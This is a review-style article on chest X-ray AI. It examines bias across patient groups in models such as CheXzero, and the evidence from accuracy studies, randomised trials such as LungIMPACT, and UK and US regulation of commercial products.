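At least on CheXpert, the evidence that CheXzero treats groups less equally than radiologists do is much weaker than the p-values suggest. The evidence that its error rates differ between groups is stronger, because it also comes from much larger datasets. The radiologists also showed gaps between groups, and the preprint by Yang and colleagues has a paragraph on the radiologists' biases that the published version leaves out.

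### One threshold for groups with different diseases

Yang and colleagues used a single threshold for all patients, as did Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Glocker and colleagues show how this can affect groups differently. Their network had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion in both Black and White patients. At the shared threshold, it missed more effusions in Black patients than in White patients but raised fewer false alarms (16% against 21%). Sensitivity plus specificity was almost the same in the two groups. The network recognized effusions equally well in both, but the threshold was effectively stricter for Black patients.

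This would also produce the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret as selective underdiagnosis, because a group's false-positive and false-negative rates change in opposite directions as it moves along its ROC curve.

A difference in disease frequency may be one reason for the stricter threshold. In CheXpert, 41% of White patients' images have an effusion label, compared with 33% of Black patients' images. Suppose an image contains a shadow that is 1.7 times as likely with an effusion as without one, and the network has learned this difference in frequency. The correct probability of an effusion is then 54% for a White patient and 46% for a Black patient. A threshold of 50% flags only the White patient, even though both images contain the same shadow.

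The share of images labelled "no finding" also varies with age. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a reply to the 2021 study, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) point out that 7 to 9% of CheXpert images of women over 40 have this label, compared with 14 to 21% for women under 40. A group that is healthier on average also tends to have a different mix of diseases among its ill members.

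To separate these effects from the model's behaviour, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and the same disease frequency.

| Error and dataset | White / Black, original test set | White / Black, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ill but called healthy, CheXpert | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% |
| Ill but called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% |
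| Missed effusion, CheXpert | 23% / 29% | 22% / 28% |
| Missed effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 16% / 21% | 15% / 20% |

The gap in "no finding" nearly vanished, so it came mostly from the make-up of the groups. The gap in effusion did not shrink, so age and disease frequency do not explain it. Both gaps were about the same when the researchers tested a network trained on the other hospital's images, which suggests that they come more from the test data than from something the network learned at one hospital.

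Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a tool that misses more disease in one group is a problem even if the disease is rarer in that group. The cause of the gap makes little difference to patients, but it determines the remedy. Developers can handle a different mix of patients by resampling or adjusting thresholds, but they need to correct wrong labels.

### Labels that hide the gap

Doctors underdiagnose some groups, and labels taken from their reports omit the same diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B have an effusion, and the reports mention all 100 in group A but only 80 in group B. One model finds all 200, while another has learned from the reports to miss the same 20 patients in group B.

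Scored against the reports, neither model misses anything in either group, so both have an underdiagnosis disparity of zero. Their scores differ only because the better model is marked as having 20 false alarms in group B, which makes it look biased. Bernhardt and colleagues make this argument about the 2021 study, which split the same datasets randomly into training and test images. They argue that the study's results cannot show whether the bias is in the model or the data, but they do not claim that the models were fair.

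Labels that radiologists make from the images, such as those for CheXpert's test set and VinDr-CXR, aren't affected by omissions in reports, but they could still contain a bias that the radiologists share.

### Recognizing a group and using that information

A network can infer a patient's sex, age and race from an X-ray, as well as the hospital. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's image embeddings and tested it on 480 MIMIC-CXR images, with equal numbers from each group. It identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, worse on age and barely better than guessing on race. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may cause the differences between groups in how often disease is missed.

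But an embedding can contain information that doesn't affect the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues compare this to sorting objects by colour using measurements that also reveal their shape. Recovering the shape from those measurements does not prove that the sorting depended on it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure directly how much classifiers depend on patient characteristics. They subtracted from each embedding the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient's characteristic, then retrained the classifiers for ten findings and recorded the drop in AUC. The table gives averages over six models.

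| Characteristic | AUC for recognizing it | Drop in AUC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest to recognize and mattered least. For CheXzero, removing race information lowered the AUC by 0.0013, while the AUCs of the best and worst of four racial groups differed by 0.059. In the six main models, removing race information reduced the difference between the best and worst racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

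Some of the difference is probably noise, because the best and worst of four groups will differ by chance, especially when some groups are small. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. The method also removes only the information about race that a linear formula can capture. A more flexible classifier could still recognize race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91, so the test could have missed a model that uses race in a more complicated way. The study is therefore evidence against the simple explanation for the gaps but doesn't rule it out.

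### Corrections that may not survive a move

The simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections. Thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds needed. Race is partly a social category that patients report inconsistently. Equalizing both false-positive and false-negative rates may also require deliberately making the model worse for one group.

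Other corrections change how the network is trained. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR for four labels, using ordinary training and five alternatives. GroupDRO, one of the alternatives, concentrates on the group with the largest errors. DANN, another, penalizes the network if a second network can identify the patient's group from the first network's features. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN closed the gap with almost no loss of AUC. In some cases, though, narrowing a gap lowered F1 or made the model's probabilities less accurate for one group than for another.

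The researchers then tested the networks on images from other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but equality between patient groups did not carry over reliably. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic, networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. In a separate example, a network trained at Stanford called ill men and ill women healthy equally often there. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points.

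A hospital choosing between models usually has no test results from its own patients. Yang and colleagues found that picking the network whose features revealed the least about age, sex and race gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This fits the idea that models use this information, and it is hard to reconcile with the small effects that Kim and colleagues measured. However, Yang and colleagues compared missed disease at a threshold across thousands of networks, while Kim and colleagues compared AUCs for fixed embeddings. The p-values for the smaller gaps, such as 10⁻⁹³, also seem to come from bootstrap resamples, so they don't show how reliable the result is.

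Corrections worked little better in other studies. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of large pretrained models for medical images, found that gaps within a dataset were similar across models and that existing corrections had limited effect. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) tested models that, like CheXzero, match images with text. Retraining them on a dataset balanced across groups made GLoRIA fairer and the others less fair.

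Rare findings are harder still to assess, because a patient group may contain only a handful of cases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined them in VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR. Which patients the models missed depended on the choice of threshold as well as the training method, even with GroupDRO and methods designed for rare findings. Taking patient groups into account when choosing thresholds reduced missed cases, but the models still missed a large share. The researchers recommend choosing thresholds this way to measure the problem, but do not consider it ready for use as a remedy in hospitals.

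## Commercial tools and randomised trials in routine care

Hospitals usually buy chest X-ray AI as a finished product with a threshold that the manufacturer has already set. The benefit depends on that threshold, on how radiologists use the output, and on whether the hospital can act on a faster or better report. Researchers have tested commercial products in four main ways, only one of which compares the software directly with radiologists.

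| Type of study | What the researchers compare | What follows for a claim of radiologist-level performance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy study with radiologists' reports | The software and everyday reports on the same X-rays | The software did or did not match radiologists as they normally work |
| Accuracy study against CT | The software and the CT scan | Nothing about radiologists, unless they read the same X-rays |
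| Randomised trial of assistance | Radiologists with the software and without it | The software does or does not help, which it can do without matching anyone |
| Randomised trial of prioritisation | A queue that the software reorders and the usual queue | Almost nothing, because the result also depends on what happens after the report |

### Four products and the reports of 72 radiologists

*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested four products on the X-rays of 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgences, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens's AI-Rad Companion. Diagnostic Imaging lists the versions tested, all of which are now at least three years old.

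The researchers compared the products with the reports that 72 radiologists had written on these patients in routine practice. Two chest radiologists, or three if they disagreed, set the reference standard, with access to all of a patient's earlier and later images. They found airspace disease (white areas that pneumonia or edema can cause), pneumothorax or pleural effusion in 669 of the patients. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result among the products.

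| | Airspace disease | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 393 | 78 | 365 |
| AUC | 0.83–0.88 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 72–91% | 63–90% | 62–95% |
| Specificity, X-rays with no more than one finding | 85–96% | 99–100% | 95–100% |
| Specificity, X-rays with four or more findings | 27–69% | 96–99% | 65–92% |

AI software missed about as many findings as radiologists did but raised more false alarms, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023). The software's alarms were correct 56 to 86% of the time for pneumothorax, compared with 96% for the radiologists' alarms, and 40 to 50% of the time for airspace disease.

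Awesome Capital's blog post *AI not ready to replace radiologists* (2023) gives false-positive rates for airspace disease of 13.7% for Annalise, 36.9% for SmartUrgences and 11.6% for the radiologists. The 36.9% is probably too high or comes from a different setting of the product. At that rate, there would be about 608 false alarms among the 1,647 patients without airspace disease, and even the most sensitive product's alarms would be correct only 37% of the time.

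Most of the false alarms came from patients with several findings at once. Among the 421 patients who had four or more findings but no airspace disease, a specificity of 27% means about 307 false alarms. In two of the RSNA's examples, all four products marked old scarring in a 71-year-old man as airspace disease and a skin fold in a 78-year-old man as a pneumothorax. The radiologists' reports were correct in both cases.

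Sensitivity was also lower for findings that were hard to see. The products detected 33 to 61% of vague airspace disease and 9 to 94% of small pneumothoraces and effusions, compared with 81 to 100% of larger findings. A product's overall sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how many small findings a hospital's patients have.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The radiologists had the patient's history and earlier X-rays, while the software had only the current image. An earlier X-ray makes it much easier to recognise scarring as old. The reference standard also favoured the radiologists, because the specialists who set it could look at earlier images too.

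In the RSNA's release, Plesner replies that radiologists work this way. The study is therefore a good test of whether a hospital could replace the reports with the software's output, but a poor test of how well software reads a single image. Plesner told Healio (2023) that software with access to patient information and earlier X-rays would very likely match radiologists, though he called this pure speculation.

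Two other features of the study probably favoured the software. Radiologists often leave expected findings out of a report, and the study could count each omission as a miss. Only four of the seven invited vendors took part, according to Awesome Capital, and a vendor that expects a poor result has good reason to decline.

Some research systems can now take more than one image. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Janus-Pro-CXR, a model that drafts reports and accepts earlier X-rays and side views. On 50 cases, adding the side view raised the graders' average score for its reports from 3.23 to 3.42. That is still well below the 4.12 average for junior radiologists' own reports in another part of the project, which used different patients.

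### One product at its factory threshold

Testing a tool at its default threshold is more demanding than measuring its AUC, because scores that rank patients well at a new hospital can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold chosen elsewhere. Researchers also cannot adjust the threshold to suit the test patients. In the Danish study, the tools had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.88 for airspace disease, but at least half of their alarms were false at the thresholds used.

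*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) reports a test of hChestXR, made by HeviAI in Istanbul, at its factory threshold of 0.50 on chest X-rays of 940 adults from hospitals in Istanbul, Izmir, Ankara and Sofia. The software returned only yes-or-no answers and marked areas, so the researchers could not calculate an AUC or try other thresholds. An alarm counted as correct only if the marked area matched an abnormality that CT confirmed and that radiologists judged visible on the X-ray.

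| Finding | Patients with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right | False alarms per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 197 | 84% | 87% | 63% | 10.5 |
| Consolidation or opacity | 172 | 77% | 82% | 49% | 15.0 |
| Atelectasis | 143 | 64% | 91% | 56% | 7.8 |
| Nodule or mass | 91 | 77% | 89% | 43% | 9.7 |
| Edema | 42 | 74% | 95% | 43% | 4.4 |
| Fracture | 32 | 91% | 98% | 58% | 2.2 |
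| Pneumothorax | 21 | 90% | 98% | 48% | 2.2 |

Across the seven findings, the software raised 540 correct alarms and 487 false ones, or about one false alarm for every two patients. All of these patients had needed a CT scan, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in a healthier group.

The share of consolidation alarms that were correct ranged from 7% to 72% across the four hospitals. The 7% must come from the Istanbul hospital, where only 14 of 299 patients had a consolidation. The published ranges fit only if the software caught 6 of those 14 and raised about 77 false alarms. Istanbul therefore accounted for more than half of the study's 141 false consolidation alarms, but less than a third of the study's patients. The low frequency of consolidation there partly explains the 7%, but not why specificity was also the lowest of the four, at about 73%. The researchers list possible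 reasons, such as equipment and the mix of patients, but cannot separate their effects with the data they have.

No radiologist read these X-rays without the CT for comparison, and the same was true of the two-vendor study in Ankara. Radiologists might also have raised many false alarms when judged against such a strict standard.

### LungIMPACT, a trial of prioritisation in England

A randomised trial can show whether a product changes what happens to patients. The largest for chest X-ray AI is LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. General practitioners in England often order a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough, and the report can take days. National guidance recommends that a patient with a suspicious X-ray have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. If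 software can pick out abnormal X-rays at once, radiologists can read those first, and patients might get a CT scan and a diagnosis sooner.

The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. The researchers randomised whole days at each site to run with or without prioritisation. On both kinds of day, the software, Qure.ai's qXR, analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could always see its markings. On days with prioritisation, it also sent an alert to the reporting queue for each X-ray it classified as abnormal. After exclusions, the analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, 45,987 from days with prioritisation and 47,339 from days without it.

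| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
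| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

The ratios compare geometric means, a kind of average that is less affected by a few very long waits. A ratio below 1 means patients moved faster with prioritisation. Reports came about 13 hours sooner, but neither the later steps nor the stage of cancer at diagnosis changed significantly.

The median time to a CT scan, 53 days, is longer than the time to a cancer diagnosis because many patients had a CT months later for unrelated reasons. These later scans could have hidden an effect, so the researchers repeated the analysis with scans done within 14 days and again found no difference.

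Only 558 patients had a lung cancer diagnosis, so the estimate for time to diagnosis is less precise. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-day reduction. The interval for the ratio includes a reduction of up to 17%, or roughly eight days, and a similar increase. A reduction of several days is still possible, but unlikely because time to CT did not change.

### Why faster reports did not bring faster diagnoses

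Patients had a CT scan on the same day after only 172 of the 93,326 X-rays, and within 72 hours after 477. The numbers were nearly equal with and without prioritisation. Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, says in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the bottleneck is the steps after the report: telling the patient, arranging the CT scan and clinic appointment, and holding the specialists' meeting.

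An earlier randomised trial, radioX, run by some of the same researchers, supports this explanation. Radiographers, who are trained to take X-rays and in some cases to report them, read the images immediately and could send patients straight to a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial did not use AI. It included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. LungIMPACT did not change the steps after the report, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of prioritisation.

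LungIMPACT tested the value of moving some X-rays up the queue, which is only one of the things qXR can do. Reporters could see the software's markings in both groups, so the trial cannot show whether having the software is better than not having it. It also provides very little evidence about whether qXR reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does, because even a perfect reader would not have sped up diagnosis if no CT appointments were free.

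### Where the software and the reports disagreed

The trial also produced data on accuracy. The software and the written report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. They skipped the other 1,756 because they had limited how many disagreements they would review for common, less serious findings.

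According to the detailed table, the review found something that needed action in 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays reviewed, or 18.8%. The abstract gives 6,750, or 23.9%, which is wrong because it subtracts the 21,511 X-rays with no actionable finding from all 28,261, and so includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. More than half of the 4,994 X-rays, 3,077, had incidental findings for the general practitioner to follow up. The reviewers recommended a CT scan for suspected lung cancer or a nodule in 1,231.

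For opacity, the most common finding, the researchers report a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.40. But they calculated these from only the 28,261 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, where errors are concentrated. They left out the 65,065 on which the two agreed. If the software was right on all of those and none showed an opacity, specificity over the whole trial would be 0.87, the highest possible value. The real figure is probably much closer to 0.87 than to 0.40. The reported sensitivity may also be too low for the same reason. The calculation also seems to include the 1,756 X-rays without a review, and the paper does not explain how the researchers classified them.

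Some of the software's apparent false alarms may have been correct. The reviewers rejected its nodule markings on 5,783 X-rays, but 150 of those led to a lung cancer diagnosis. The cancer may have been elsewhere in the lung, or the reviewers may have missed it because they were also judging flat images.

The researchers also looked back at whether the software and the report had classified the X-rays of the 558 patients with lung cancer as abnormal for any reason.

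| Software | Report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software flagged 503 of the cancers (90%) and the reports flagged 472 (85%). The table does not show that the software is better at finding lung cancer, because it includes only people with cancer and so gives no false-alarm rate. The software may have called more X-rays abnormal overall. "Abnormal" also includes findings unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. The people who wrote the reports could see the software's markings, so in the 53 cases that only the software flagged, a person wrote a normal report despite the alert. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few in which the reporter made a definite error, but they consider this group worth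 a detailed study. If even a third of the 53 had an abnormality that a doctor could have acted on, about 18 people could have had an earlier diagnosis.

### Other randomised trials

Trials that compare radiologists working with and without software are more relevant to accuracy. *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the health check-up centre of Seoul National University Hospital. The trial covered 10,476 people and 11,062 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening*. Radiologists who used the software found more actionable nodules (ones that need follow-up) and did not refer more people unnecessarily.

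The trial's main strength is its ordinary mix of patients. Only 1.1% of the X-rays showed an actionable nodule, while nearly half of the cases are abnormal in some enriched studies, according to an editorial by the radiologist William Auffermann summarized in AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*. But that is only about 120 X-rays, all from one hospital, and the radiologists knew when they were using the software. The trial shows that the software helped these radiologists, but not that it would have done as well as they did on its own.

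Bai and colleagues randomly assigned junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without draft reports from Janus-Pro-CXR. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 296 patients, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before doctors used them. With the drafts, the average time per report fell from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, and the graders' average quality score rose from 4.12 to 4.36. At least three graders preferred the assisted report in 54.3% of cases and the model's unedited draft in 30.4%. The drafts helped the junior radiologists, although most were not as good as the reports the radiologists wrote without them.

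Other trials have no results yet. RADICAL, in Glasgow, is testing whether prioritising X-rays with Qure.ai's software shortens the time to CT for patients with lung cancer. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) sets out the plan for LuAna, which tests whether AI helps general practitioners detect five kinds of abnormality. In its stepped-wedge design, every site starts without the software and the sites switch to it one after another in random order. Comparing each site before and after the switch reduces the effect of differences between sites.

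Hospitals have also compared results before and after introducing the software, but these comparisons are much weaker evidence. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a person to guide patients through the process, so the software's contribution is unknown. The changes cost an extra £3.59 per X-ray.

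### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

Some developers make a narrower claim, that software can identify normal X-rays and report them itself. It has to avoid calling an abnormal X-ray normal, but it doesn't have to match a radiologist at naming diseases. Developers therefore set the threshold for very high sensitivity and accept that many normal X-rays will still go to a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28 to 67%.

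The number of mistakes depends on how many patients have disease. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), 1 to 20% of X-rays in preventive screening show disease. The table shows results for 1,000 X-rays, with an assumed sensitivity of 99% and specificity at either end of the range.

| | Screening, 10% abnormal | Hospital patients, 50% abnormal |
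|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays that the software reports | 252 to 603 | 140 to 335 |
| Abnormal X-rays that it reports as normal | 1 | 5 |
| Share of its reports that are wrong | 0.2 to 0.4% | 1.5 to 3.4% |

Screening is the better place to start, because the software saves more work and makes fewer mistakes there. In an earlier Danish study by Plesner's group, the software did best on outpatients, where it could identify normal X-rays at a rate of 11.6%, according to a 2023 RSNA release.

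It is less clear how these error rates compare with those of radiologists, who also miss abnormalities. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* covers a later study by Plesner's group, in which the software made fewer critical misses than physicians in many cases, with a rate of just over 1% at a sensitivity of 95.4%. For a useful comparison, researchers have to grade how serious each miss is, because some matter much more than others and an ordinary sensitivity figure counts them all equally.

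"Normal" is also hard to define. Changes that are unremarkable in an 80-year-old may need investigation in a 25-year-old, and studies have defined normal differently. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Unlike a radiologist who knows the history, a program given only the image cannot recommend one.

Monitoring becomes harder too, because no radiologist looks at the X-rays that the software clears. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of them. The sample would have to be large, because if one in 253 cleared X-rays is abnormal, as at the low end of the screening example, a check of 100 has about a two-in-three chance of finding no mistakes.

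Other software drafts a report on every X-ray for a radiologist to check. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), a systematic review, describes a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI's preliminary chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. The reviewers rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, so they may have been judging wording and style as well as accuracy.

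### What regulators allow

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments and tools to use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) recommends more research on 13 products and says hospitals should not base clinical decisions on them until more evidence is available. Hospitals that already use one may continue, but only as part of an evaluation and alongside a clinician. NICE last reviewed the guidance in February 2025, when it removed one product that is no longer on sale in the UK.

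NICE based its decision more on the lack of relevant studies than on poor results. Its reviewers found no published evidence for 10 of the 14 products they originally assessed. They found only one study of patients referred by general practitioners, and it compared the software's own readings with a radiologist's, although UK hospitals use the two together. Patients referred by general practitioners are less likely to be ill than hospital patients and may have less advanced disease, so NICE did not expect accuracy figures from hospitals to apply to them. It named LungIMPACT as a trial that might supply useful evidence on prioritisation.

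Automatic reporting is illegal in the UK for now because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. In Europe, Oxipit has a CE mark, the approval needed for sale there, for software that automatically reports X-rays with no abnormality. NICE's guidance covers an Oxipit product, ChestLink, yet NICE states that none of the software it assessed is approved for autonomous diagnosis. This may be consistent with the CE mark if NICE doesn't count declaring an X-ray normal as a diagnosis, but it doesn't discuss this in the guidance.

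UK policy on chest X-ray AI may change soon. In February 2026, NICE announced a programme under which the health service will pay for selected technologies nationally, as it already does for medicines (HTN, *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out*, 2026). According to NICE, ministers have referred chest X-ray AI for suspected lung cancer to the programme, subject to further evidence. The government has also pledged £20 million to roll out AI X-ray tools across the health service by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*), although NICE's guidance still limits the lung cancer tools to research.

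The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let many more products onto the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks suspected abnormalities. The product runs on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use and then adapted. It was cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Substantial equivalence does not mean that the device matches a radiologist. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Aidoc software that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The designation gives Aidoc closer contact with the FDA and a faster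 review, but the company still needs clearance before it can sell the feature.
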